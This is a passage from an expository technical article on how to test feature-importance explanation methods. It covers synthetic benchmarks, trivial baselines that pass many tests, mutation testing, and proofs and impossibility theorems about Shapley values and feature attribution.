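Method A does better by order and by cosine distance, and Method B does better by Euclidean distance. Both fail if every score has to be within 0.01 of the correct one. In Carmichael and Scheirer's study, LIME and MAPLE also swapped places depending on the distance measure.

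Importance scores can also be close to the true values on average but rank the features in the wrong order. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues built a dataset from equations for the energy used in travel and trained a neural network on it. LIME reached 0.76 out of 1 on a measure based on Euclidean distance, but it put all four features in the correct order in fewer than one case in a thousand. Guessing would succeed in one case in 24. A result so far below chance suggests a systematic difference between LIME's scores and the true ones. They also rescaled the distances by the largest one in the dataset, so a few extreme cases can make all the others look close.

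Measures of overlap test only whether the right features are among the top ones, and the number of features in the dataset limits what they can detect. Ayad and colleagues report that some methods shared 90% of their ten most important features on an income dataset. That dataset has only 11 features, so any two selections of ten share at least nine, and 90% is the lowest agreement possible.

Which failures show up also depends on whether the measure penalises omissions. One measure in XAI-TRIS is the share of all importance that falls on the figures. A method that highlights part of a figure and nothing else gets the maximum score, which is fair if the model uses only that part. Another measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the figures contain and counts how many lie inside the figures, so it penalises the same method for the pixels it left out.

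Liu and colleagues compared five measures on a single neural network trained on data with ρ = 0.5. The table includes breakDown, a method that greedily picks the features with the largest effect on the output, and random scores as a baseline. Higher values are better for every measure except infidelity.

| Measure | SHAPR | MAPLE | breakDown | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.799 | 0.478 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
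| Monotonicity | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.525 |
| Removing top features and retraining | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.329 | 0.380 |
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.930 | 0.530 | −0.127 | 0.004 |
| Infidelity | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

SHAPR did best on three measures, MAPLE did best on infidelity, and breakDown did best on monotonicity. Monotonicity checks whether the effects of features, added one at a time, follow the order of their scores. The lead breakDown had on monotonicity means little, because random scores came within 0.04 of it, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 over ten trials. LIME did slightly worse than random scores. The printed formula for monotonicity also counts the opposite of what the accompanying text describes.

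Liu and colleagues then imitated a real dataset about wine quality. They generated normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real ones and labelled each row according to the most similar real wines. They used a decision tree as the model, and again removed the top features and retrained. MAPLE came first with 0.818. SHAPR, which had been best on this measure, came last with 0.549, below the 0.698 of random scores. Because both the data and the model had changed, we cannot tell from the two results which change caused SHAPR to lose its lead.

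## How much is a pass worth?

No number of passes can prove a general property, but a pass can still be evidence for one. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test gives a claim real support only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false.

A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. To pass on the eleven probability datasets, a method has to produce 22 scores, each correct to within 0.01. That is a severe test of the claim that its scores are more than arbitrary numbers. But it doesn't test whether the method detects interactions, because mutual information doesn't account for them and was still certain to pass.

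The value of a pass depends on the test's severity. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of having a property, and every method with the property passes the test. If 90% of methods without it would pass too, a pass raises that chance to only 53%. If 5% of them would pass, a pass raises it to 95%. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to claims in this way, but her account also implies that we should check how easily a method without the property could pass before trusting the result.

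### A model that ignores the data

Pries and colleagues list the 20 methods that passed the most of their eighteen tests. One of them, called "null", passed ten tests, as many as mutual information did, and outscored 424 of the 468 methods.

In the R Project's list of caret's models, "null" is the name of the "Non-Informative Model". According to the R Project's *Fit a simple, non-informative model*, this model doesn't use the features and predicts the training data's most common class for every row.

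The study combines this model with a scoring method from another R package, vip. Greenwell and Boehmke explain in *Variable Importance Plots* (2020) that the method plots the model's average prediction against the values of one feature and measures how flat the curve is. According to the R Project's *Variance-based variable importance*, the default score for numeric features is the standard deviation of the curve's height. If a model always predicts the same class, every curve is flat, so every feature should score zero.

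Pries and colleagues don't print the scores for this entry, but we can work out from their test definitions which tests a method that always returns zero would pass. The next table shows the derivation for this method and for a second one that also ignores the data and gives each of n features a score of 1/n.

| Requirement | Every feature scores 0 | Every feature scores 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to 1, or to 0 if the features are useless | fail | fail |
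| A feature without new information leaves the sum unchanged | pass | pass |
| Equally informative features get equal scores | pass | pass |
| No score is below 0 | pass | pass |
| No score is above 1 | pass | pass |
| A score is at least the feature's own v divided by n | fail | pass |
| No score exceeds v for all features together | pass | fail |
| Null-independent features score 0 | pass | fail |
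| Only null-independent features score 0 | fail | pass |
| A feature that determines Y scores 1 and two useless ones score 0 | fail | fail |
| No feature scores higher than one that determines Y | pass (tie) | pass (tie) |
| A coarser version of a feature does not score higher | pass | pass |
| Adding a feature can raise a score | fail | fail |
| Adding a feature can lower a score | fail | pass |
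| Adding a clone does not raise the original's score | pass | pass |
| The order of the columns does not matter | pass | pass |
| XOR features score one half each, with or without a useless third column | fail | fail |
| Probability datasets give p and 1−p | fail | fail |
| **Passes** | **10** | **11** |

The all-zero rule passes ten tests and fails eight, as the null entry did. The study's breakdown for the top 20 methods also fits, since all 20 passed the tests on negative scores, coarser features and clones, and 19 failed the test on the sum. The second rule, which only counts the columns, passes eleven tests and would tie for second place with Cramér's V and the other runners-up.

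These passes are all correct, because a method that always returns zero does give clones equal scores and ignore column order on every dataset. But the number of such properties a method has is not a measure of its quality. Haufe and colleagues similarly consider the axioms in the theoretical literature meaningful sanity checks but not a definition of a correct explanation.

Many of the requirements only forbid something, such as a negative score or a rise after cloning, so a method that ignores the data can easily meet them. Meeting them is more informative when the method must also meet a requirement that forces it to respond to the data. For example, the all-zero rule gives zero to every feature, including the null-independent ones, and the 1/n rule gives zero to none. A method has to respond to the data to give zero to the null-independent features and no others. At most 97 of the 468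 methods gave zero to only those features.

A fairer count could leave out the eight tests that both rules pass. Of the remaining ten, the all-zero rule passes two and the 1/n rule passes three.

### Measuring what the tests can catch

Running trivial methods like these is the easiest way to check a set of tests. Another useful baseline is a method that returns new random numbers between 0 and 1 on every run. It would usually pass four or five of the eighteen tests. It would pass both range tests and almost certainly both existence tests, because some scores are bound to rise and others to fall between runs. It would also have about an even chance of passing the test that only null-independent features score zero.

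Baselines are just as important when a test measures a degree of agreement. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, measured overlap with the ground truth on their three-feature table but included no such baseline. The table's labels come from a sum of three sine curves weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the trained network's slopes follow this rule, a method that always gave each feature an importance of one third would average an overlap of about 0.72. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all scored below that.

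For their bird silhouettes, the researchers also used a measure on which a random map scores 0.5.

| Method | Score (random map = 0.5) | Overlap with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.293 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.848 | 0.342 |
| RISE | 0.573 | 0.343 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.555 | 0.380 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.378 |

Four of the six methods are close to random on the first measure, and three of those four have the highest overlap. LIME and KernelSHAP do well on the first measure because they start from a program that separates the bird from the background. A baseline that highlighted the whole bird evenly would show how much of their lead comes from that program alone.

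Trivial baselines are crude, and real methods usually have subtler faults. Software engineers address this problem with mutation testing. They plant a small fault in a copy of a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and see whether any test fails. They repeat this with many faults to measure what share the tests catch.

The same can be done with feature importance methods. The table below shows which tests would detect each of four faults, added one at a time to a correct Shapley method. The numbers in brackets are the faulty method's scores.

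| Planted fault | Eleven probability datasets | XOR, scores must be equal | XOR, scores must be one half | Y = X plus a clone, scores must be one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each feature alone | missed | missed (0, 0) | caught | caught (1, 1) |
| Adds features only in column order | missed | caught (0, 1) | caught | caught (1, 0) |
| Counts only what a feature adds last | missed | missed (1, 1) | caught | caught (0, 0) |
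| Gives every feature 1/n | caught | missed (½, ½) | missed | missed |

The eleven probability datasets catch only one fault, while XOR with exact scores catches three. XOR plus one probability dataset, such as the one with p = 0.3, catches all four. Adding a dataset therefore helps only if it catches a fault the others miss. The result also depends on which faults the tester thinks to plant, so a perfect record doesn't rule out other faults.

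Researchers have also checked the measures used to judge explanations. Hedström and colleagues (2023) test whether a measure stays stable under negligible changes and reacts to destructive ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four such studies and report that all of them found many common measures unreliable or unstable across settings. Miró-Nicolau wrote two of the four with other co-authors, so they are not fully independent support. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also cite a 2026 review that counted more than 400 measures, so the problem is large.

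### What random datasets add

Choosing datasets by hand can make a test severe against a particular fault, but it gives no estimate of how often a method fails. Drawing datasets at random from a generator does. If a method fails on a share q of the generator's datasets, the probability that it passes n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

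because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000 draws, below about 0.3%.

The bound does not apply to the 28 datasets of Pries and colleagues, because the researchers chose them for their structure instead of sampling them from a distribution. The bound also holds for only one method at a time. If 468 methods each had a failure rate of 3/n, about 23 would pass all n draws by chance.

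More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of datasets the generator produces. If it produces only probability datasets, mutual information will never fail, and the tester will correctly conclude that the method's failure rate on such datasets is tiny. An important failure can be very rare even with a broad generator. Suppose the generator fills in the target column of a truth table at random, with all combinations of the binary features equally common. Mutual information fails completely if it gives every feature zero although the target varies, as on XOR. Mathematicians have counted the tables with this structure.

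| Binary features | Possible tables | Complete failures | Share | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 646 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 3,140,060 | 0.07% | about 4,100 |

With five features, a tester who drew 1,000 random tables would have about an even chance of never seeing this failure. A tester who suspected that the method ignored interactions would find the failure with the first dataset they built. Unlike hand-picked datasets, though, random draws can also reveal failures that nobody suspected.

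### From built data to real data

A pass on built data would be worth more if it predicted how a method performs on real data. This is hard to measure directly because nobody has the correct importance scores for real data, so most of the evidence is indirect.

The 2026 results of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest caution, because rankings changed even from one built dataset to another. The gradient matched the ground truth almost perfectly on the table but did no better than a random map at locating the important parts of the silhouettes. KernelSHAP did well at locating those parts, with a score of 0.848, but got exactly 0.5 on the time series. The researchers conclude that no method is best for every task, and they describe tests on built data as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement. The three tests used different models, settings and ways of removing features,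 so those differences, rather than the kind of data, may have changed the rankings. Still, a real application usually differs from a benchmark in all of these respects.

Failures don't always carry over either: in *XAI-Units*, the gradient-based methods had smaller errors on the trained network than on the handcrafted one.

With text, a tester can compromise by planting a known cue in real sentences, as Zhou and colleagues did with the articles in beer reviews. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings and colleagues planted cues in the training data of two kinds of text classifier, one based on BERT, an early language model. Some popular versions of importance methods did badly even on the simplest cues. The researchers recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model, which suggests they don't expect a pass on one combination to carry over to another.

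Test results from synthetic data are even harder to extend to today's large language models. A tester can train such a model further on text with a planted cue, but the result then applies to the modified model and that cue. A model that writes a page of text also makes hundreds of predictions, one for each word or part of a word, so the tester has to decide which of them the scores should explain. A pass on a table with three columns gives almost no evidence about how a method performs on these models, because the method could still have any fault that appears only with long inputs.

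Built data is still useful for testing. Liu and colleagues point out that many evaluation measures require the model's expected output when only some features are known. Testers can compute this from the known distribution of built data, but can only estimate it on real data, often badly if the combination of values is rare. They can also change one property of built data, such as the correlation between features, and keep the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues see such tests as a way to improve methods before running expensive studies with people.

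The main alternative is to ask people to mark the important features. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online overview of evaluation methods that these labels measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it describes the model's reasoning. The model may have learned a spurious pattern, or a valid one that the labellers didn't think of. Built data avoids this problem if it allows only one way to reach the right answer, but DFKI adds that not every synthetic dataset meets this condition.

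Real data can also hide a fault completely, because a suppressor with a high score may look like a discovery.

Built data is a limited test because its designers include only the difficulties they know about. Real datasets have missing values, measurement errors and dependencies that nobody has described, and a generator that leaves these out can't show how a method performs when they are present. Popular benchmarks also become less severe over time as developers adjust their methods until they pass. A pass is then no longer surprising, and the rule of three no longer applies because the method was fitted to the draws. New draws from the same generator restore the bound but don't make the generator more realistic.

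## What can establish that a method has a property?

A proof can cover every dataset in a class, including those nobody has built. The most direct kind starts from the method's definition.

### Proving the clone property

In the tests described earlier, 365 methods passed the requirement that adding a clone must not raise the original feature's score. Pries and colleagues proved that their own method meets this requirement on every dataset.

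Suppose the dataset has N features, and let D(S) = v(S ∪ {X}) − v(S) be what X adds to a set S of other features. The Shapley score of X is the sum of all these contributions, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the size of S:

$$\phi_X = \sum_{S} w(|S|, N)\,D(S), \qquad w(s,N) = \frac{s!\,(N-s-1)!}{N!}.$$

After someone adds a clone of X, there are N + 1 features, and S may or may not contain the clone. If it does, X adds nothing to S, because its information is already there. Those terms are all zero. The remaining sets are the same as before and X adds the same amount to each, but the weights have changed:

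$$\frac{w(|S|, N+1)}{w(|S|, N)} = \frac{N-|S|}{N+1} < 1.$$

Each contribution now has a smaller weight. If no contribution is negative, the sum cannot rise, which completes the proof. On XOR, X₁ contributes to only one set, for which the ratio is 1/3, so cloning lowered its score from 1/2 to 1/6.

The proof assumes that v never falls when we add a feature to a set. The dependency function satisfies this assumption because, when we remove a feature, the probabilities for Y become averages of the more detailed probabilities. Averaging can cancel shifts in opposite directions, but it can't make the average shift larger.

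SHAP's value function is the model's expected output, which can fall, and there the property fails. Take a perfect XOR classifier and an input where both features are 1, so the output is 0. The expected output is 1/2 if we know neither feature or only one of them, and 0 if we know both. Each feature therefore scores −1/4. If the dataset also contains a clone of X₁, the conditional version of SHAP gives X₁ a score of −1/12, which is higher. (Its absolute size has fallen.)

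The proof uses only one property of the dependency function, which is that adding a feature to a set never lowers its value. Mutual information also has this property, so the proof covers a Shapley method that uses mutual information as v.

### Algebra over a whole family

A calculation with symbols instead of numbers can settle a question for infinitely many datasets. Pries and colleagues use one to prove that their method gives p and 1−p on the probability datasets for every p. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for normally distributed noise that cover every choice of variances and correlation.

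The same formulas show exactly when a method fails. Permutation importance, for example, gives the suppressor a score of zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated or feature 1 contains no noise. But the formulas don't cover other kinds of noise or other models.

### Checking every Boolean function

It is also possible to check every case in some classes larger than the 16 datasets with two binary features. A Boolean function takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) treats each Boolean function of three or four inputs as a classifier and compares the Shapley values of its features with a definition of relevance taken from logic.

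That definition is based on sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if holding its features at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

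One of their examples is the classifier

$$f = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3),$$

which returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this output, and neither is enough without the other. No other irreducible set is sufficient, so feature 3 is irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 0, 1) on the features in S, with every input equally likely.

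| Fixed features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| All | 0 |

Feature 3 raises the average by 1/4 if it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders. It also adds 1/4 if it arrives just after feature 2, which happens in a sixth of them. Once feature 1 is fixed, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

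$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18.$$

The same calculation gives −1/4 for feature 1 and −3/8 for feature 2. The three values add up to −1/2, which is the output (0) minus the average output (1/2).

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers checked all 65,536 functions of four variables on all 16 possible inputs, or 1,048,576 combinations.

| Disagreement | Functions where it occurs for at least one input | Share |
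|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| For the same input, a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

These shares would be lower if the researchers had counted inputs instead of functions, because one input out of 16 is enough for a function to count. The researchers found 105,184 cases in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, so this happened for at most 10% of the combinations of function and input.

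The functions people train are also not a random sample from this list. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset. No relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees.

With five inputs, there are 137 billion combinations of function and input to check. A short proof shows that renaming the features, swapping 0 and 1 in a feature, or swapping the two classes changes neither relevance nor the size of the Shapley values, so checking one function from each group of equivalent functions is enough. The 65,536 functions of four inputs form only 222 such groups, and the 4 billion functions of five inputs form 616,126.

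With two inputs, there are four groups, few enough to check by hand:

| Group | Functions | Does an irrelevant feature have a non-zero score? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 2 | No |
| Output copies or reverses one feature | 4 | No |
| AND, OR and their variants | 8 | Yes, for some inputs |
| XOR and its mirror image | 2 | No |

### From four features to any number

An exhaustive search of small functions proves nothing about larger ones, so the disagreements could have disappeared with more features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) ruled this out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using constructions that work at any size.

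For the first kind of disagreement, they take two different functions g and h of the same features, where h is 1 whenever g is 1. They add a switch feature and define a new classifier that returns g if the switch is 0 and h if it is 1. Then they pick an input where the switch is 1 and both g and h return 0.

The switch is irrelevant to this prediction. If a sufficient set includes the switch, its other features must force h to be 0, and g is 0 whenever h is 0. The output therefore stays at 0 without the switch, so the set isn't irreducible.

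But the switch has a positive Shapley value. Setting it to 1 replaces g with h, which can't lower the average output, and it raises the average when no other feature is fixed, because h is 1 for some inputs where g is 0. So none of the switch's contributions are negative, and at least one is positive.

This construction works for any number of features from three up. Other constructions give a relevant feature a score of zero for every odd number of features from three up, and produce both failures together for every even number from four up. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. One such classifier returns 1 only if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. When all four features are 1, the output is 0 because of the first three features, and x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ scores 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each.

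The proofs give only weak lower limits on how common these cases are. For four features, they show that at least two functions have both zero-related failures, whereas the search found 2,592. The search gives exact frequencies but stops at four features, so only the proofs cover larger functions.

### Were Shapley values meant to measure relevance?

Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge in their first paper the possible objection that some methods try only to rank features by importance, not to select relevant ones. The Shapley value does guarantee a score of zero to a feature that never changes v. In the example with three features, feature 3 changes v twice, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

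An even simpler case shows the disagreement. A lender approves applicants only if they have enough income and no earlier default. One applicant has enough income but has defaulted. The default alone guarantees a refusal, so income is irrelevant. But if all four combinations of income and default history are equally likely, income still gets a Shapley value of +1/8, and default history gets −3/8.

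The +1/8 is correct as a sign that income counted in the applicant's favour, and would be wrong only as a reason for the refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that Shapley values are widely said to measure influence, and quote an early promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. The dispute is about whether "influence" means moving the average output or helping to guarantee this particular output.

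The objection is weaker when people use the scores as a ranking. In the classifier with x₄, someone who wanted a different decision might start by changing x₄, because it has the largest score. This would not change the output, which the other three features already fix at 0.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) restated the argument with a decision tree, and *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version. NeurIPS had rejected the paper that contained the general constructions.

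In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a different value function would offer a practical solution. For some classes of classifier, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Computing a Shapley score that was zero for irrelevant features, and only for those, would solve the same problem.

Later work tried this approach anyway. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. It proposes other value functions and a simple change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), a set of features has value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so a feature gets credit when adding it to a set makes the set sufficient for the prediction.

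With this value function, the score of a feature is the share of orders in which it completes a sufficient set. A short proof shows that the score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant:

- If a feature belongs to an irreducible sufficient set, some order puts the rest of that set first and the feature next. The feature then completes the set and gets credit.
- If a feature ever completes a sufficient set, that set contains an irreducible one. The irreducible set must include the feature, because the features that came before it were not sufficient.

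For the input (1, 0, 1), the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In the lending example, the default gets 1 and income gets 0, so the scores no longer show that income counted in the applicant's favour. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wants the reason for the refusal, but it removes information that a developer would need to study how the model weighs income.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) recommends against the existing definition and proves that two classifiers with identical predictions always get identical corrected scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls scores "misleading" if they break the rule that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. By that definition, the proofs establish that Shapley values based on average output can be misleading. Whether they mislead a user depends on what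 that user thinks a non-zero score means.

### Impossibility theorems

The classifiers above are counterexamples to one method. An impossibility theorem shows that every method with certain properties must have such counterexamples, including methods not yet invented.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on reference data. A method is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model, so in a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

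The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores, such as whether slightly increasing a feature's value would raise the output. Three models with a single feature show the problem. The table gives their outputs at five feature values, and each model is linear between neighboring values.

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
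| Model B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Model C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The reference data contain the values −2 and 2 equally often, so each model's average output is −1. At a feature value of 0, all three models return 0. A complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 in every model. But near 0, the output rises with the feature in model A, falls in model B and stays the same in model C.

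Now take any rule that turns the score into a yes or no answer to "does the output rise?", even a rule that involves chance. It sees the same score for A and B, so it answers yes with the same probability q for both. Its sensitivity, the chance of a yes when yes is correct, is q for model A. Its specificity, the chance of a no when no is correct, is 1 − q for model B. In the worst case over all models,

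$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and answered yes with probability q would do equally well.

The argument needs a model class with functions that behave differently near the input but get the same score because of their outputs elsewhere. It also needs reference data that extend beyond the input's immediate surroundings. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) calls the required model classes "moderately rich" and notes that neural networks easily qualify. Linear models don't qualify. For f = wx + b, the score is w times the input's distance from the reference average, so a user who knows that distance can work out the slope unless the distance is zero.

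The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete. Its values for the three models are 1, −1 and 0, which correctly answer the question. A user could also answer it by evaluating the model at a feature value of 0.1. The bound describes the worst models in the class. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained networks come close to it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different conflict, which arises when a model is retrained. They want a ranking of features to meet three conditions:

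- It agrees with the importance scores of whichever model it explains.
- It stays the same for all models that the training procedure can produce.
- It puts one feature above the other in every pair.

Suppose two features are strongly correlated, and training with different random seeds produces one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. The ranking must place one feature above the other and keep the same order for both models. If it places the first feature higher, it contradicts the second model's scores.

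The proof is this short because its conditions are strong, especially the requirement that the ranking never change from model to model. Its practical importance depends on whether training really produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting a tie when neither feature is consistently ahead, which gives up the third condition.

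### Proofs that a computer has checked

A written proof can contain mistakes. Pries and colleagues' proof of the clone property ends by remarking that cloning X lowers its score if X is null-independent. The condition should be "not null-independent", since a null-independent feature scores zero whether or not it is cloned. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but a program that checked each step would have rejected the sentence.

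Caraker and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Their Lean code contains 305 theorems and lemmas, though only 80 have proofs of at least five lines. While translating their work, they found two contradictions in their original assumptions that ordinary review had missed. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would have accepted false theorems derived from them. The researchers therefore constructed a case in which all 14 of their assumptions about models and scores hold at once.

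They believe this is the first machine-checked impossibility result in explainable AI. It concerns rankings, though, and does not verify a program that computes importance scores.

Lean also can't check whether the assumptions hold for real software. The impossibility theorem assumes only that there is a pair of models that rank two features in opposite orders. A second result, about boosted trees such as XGBoost, also assumes a formula for how often the trees split on each of several correlated features. This formula implies that the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others in its group, where ρ is the correlation.

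The researchers compared this ratio with the split counts of actual XGBoost models. They built datasets with 2,000 rows and ten features in two correlated groups of five, and trained 100-tree models with 30 random seeds.

| Correlation | Ratio from the theorem | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
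| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the theorem's ratio is more than twice as large as any of these measurements. One reason is that the theorem assumes a split captures all the information in a feature, but a single split only separates low values from high ones. For a normally distributed feature, that captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore multiply ρ² by a factor fitted to the measurements. With a factor of 0.60 for trees with one split, the formula gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. They describe the ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions.

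### From the formula to the code

A theorem can prove that a formula has a property, but software often computes only an approximation of that formula. Computing an exact Shapley value requires v for every set of features, so most programs use a sample of sets or orders.

Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values on the decision trees from their six datasets, for which the exact values can be computed quickly. They gave the software uniformly drawn data to match the assumptions of the exact calculation. The two sets of scores ranked the features in the same order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.53%. For more than 70% of the inputs, the software put at least five pairs of features in the wrong order. Some of these errors may be harmless, because even a tiny inaccuracy will rank one feature above another when their exact scores are equal. But users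 can't assume that a theorem about exact Shapley values also applies to the software's output.

The clone property can be lost in the same way. In the proof, the ratio of the weights can be as high as N/(N + 1), so with 20 features a clone may lower the original's score by as little as 1/21, or about 5%, for example when the 20 features are already copies of each other. If the sampling error is larger than that, the estimated score may rise after cloning even though the exact score falls.

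Small built datasets are also useful for checking a method's code, because they allow an exact calculation. For the classifier that returns x₂ or x₃ depending on x₁, a program for Shapley values should return −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8 at the input (1, 0, 1) if it treats all eight inputs as equally likely. Because nothing is trained, a mismatch beyond the tolerance must come from the code or its settings.
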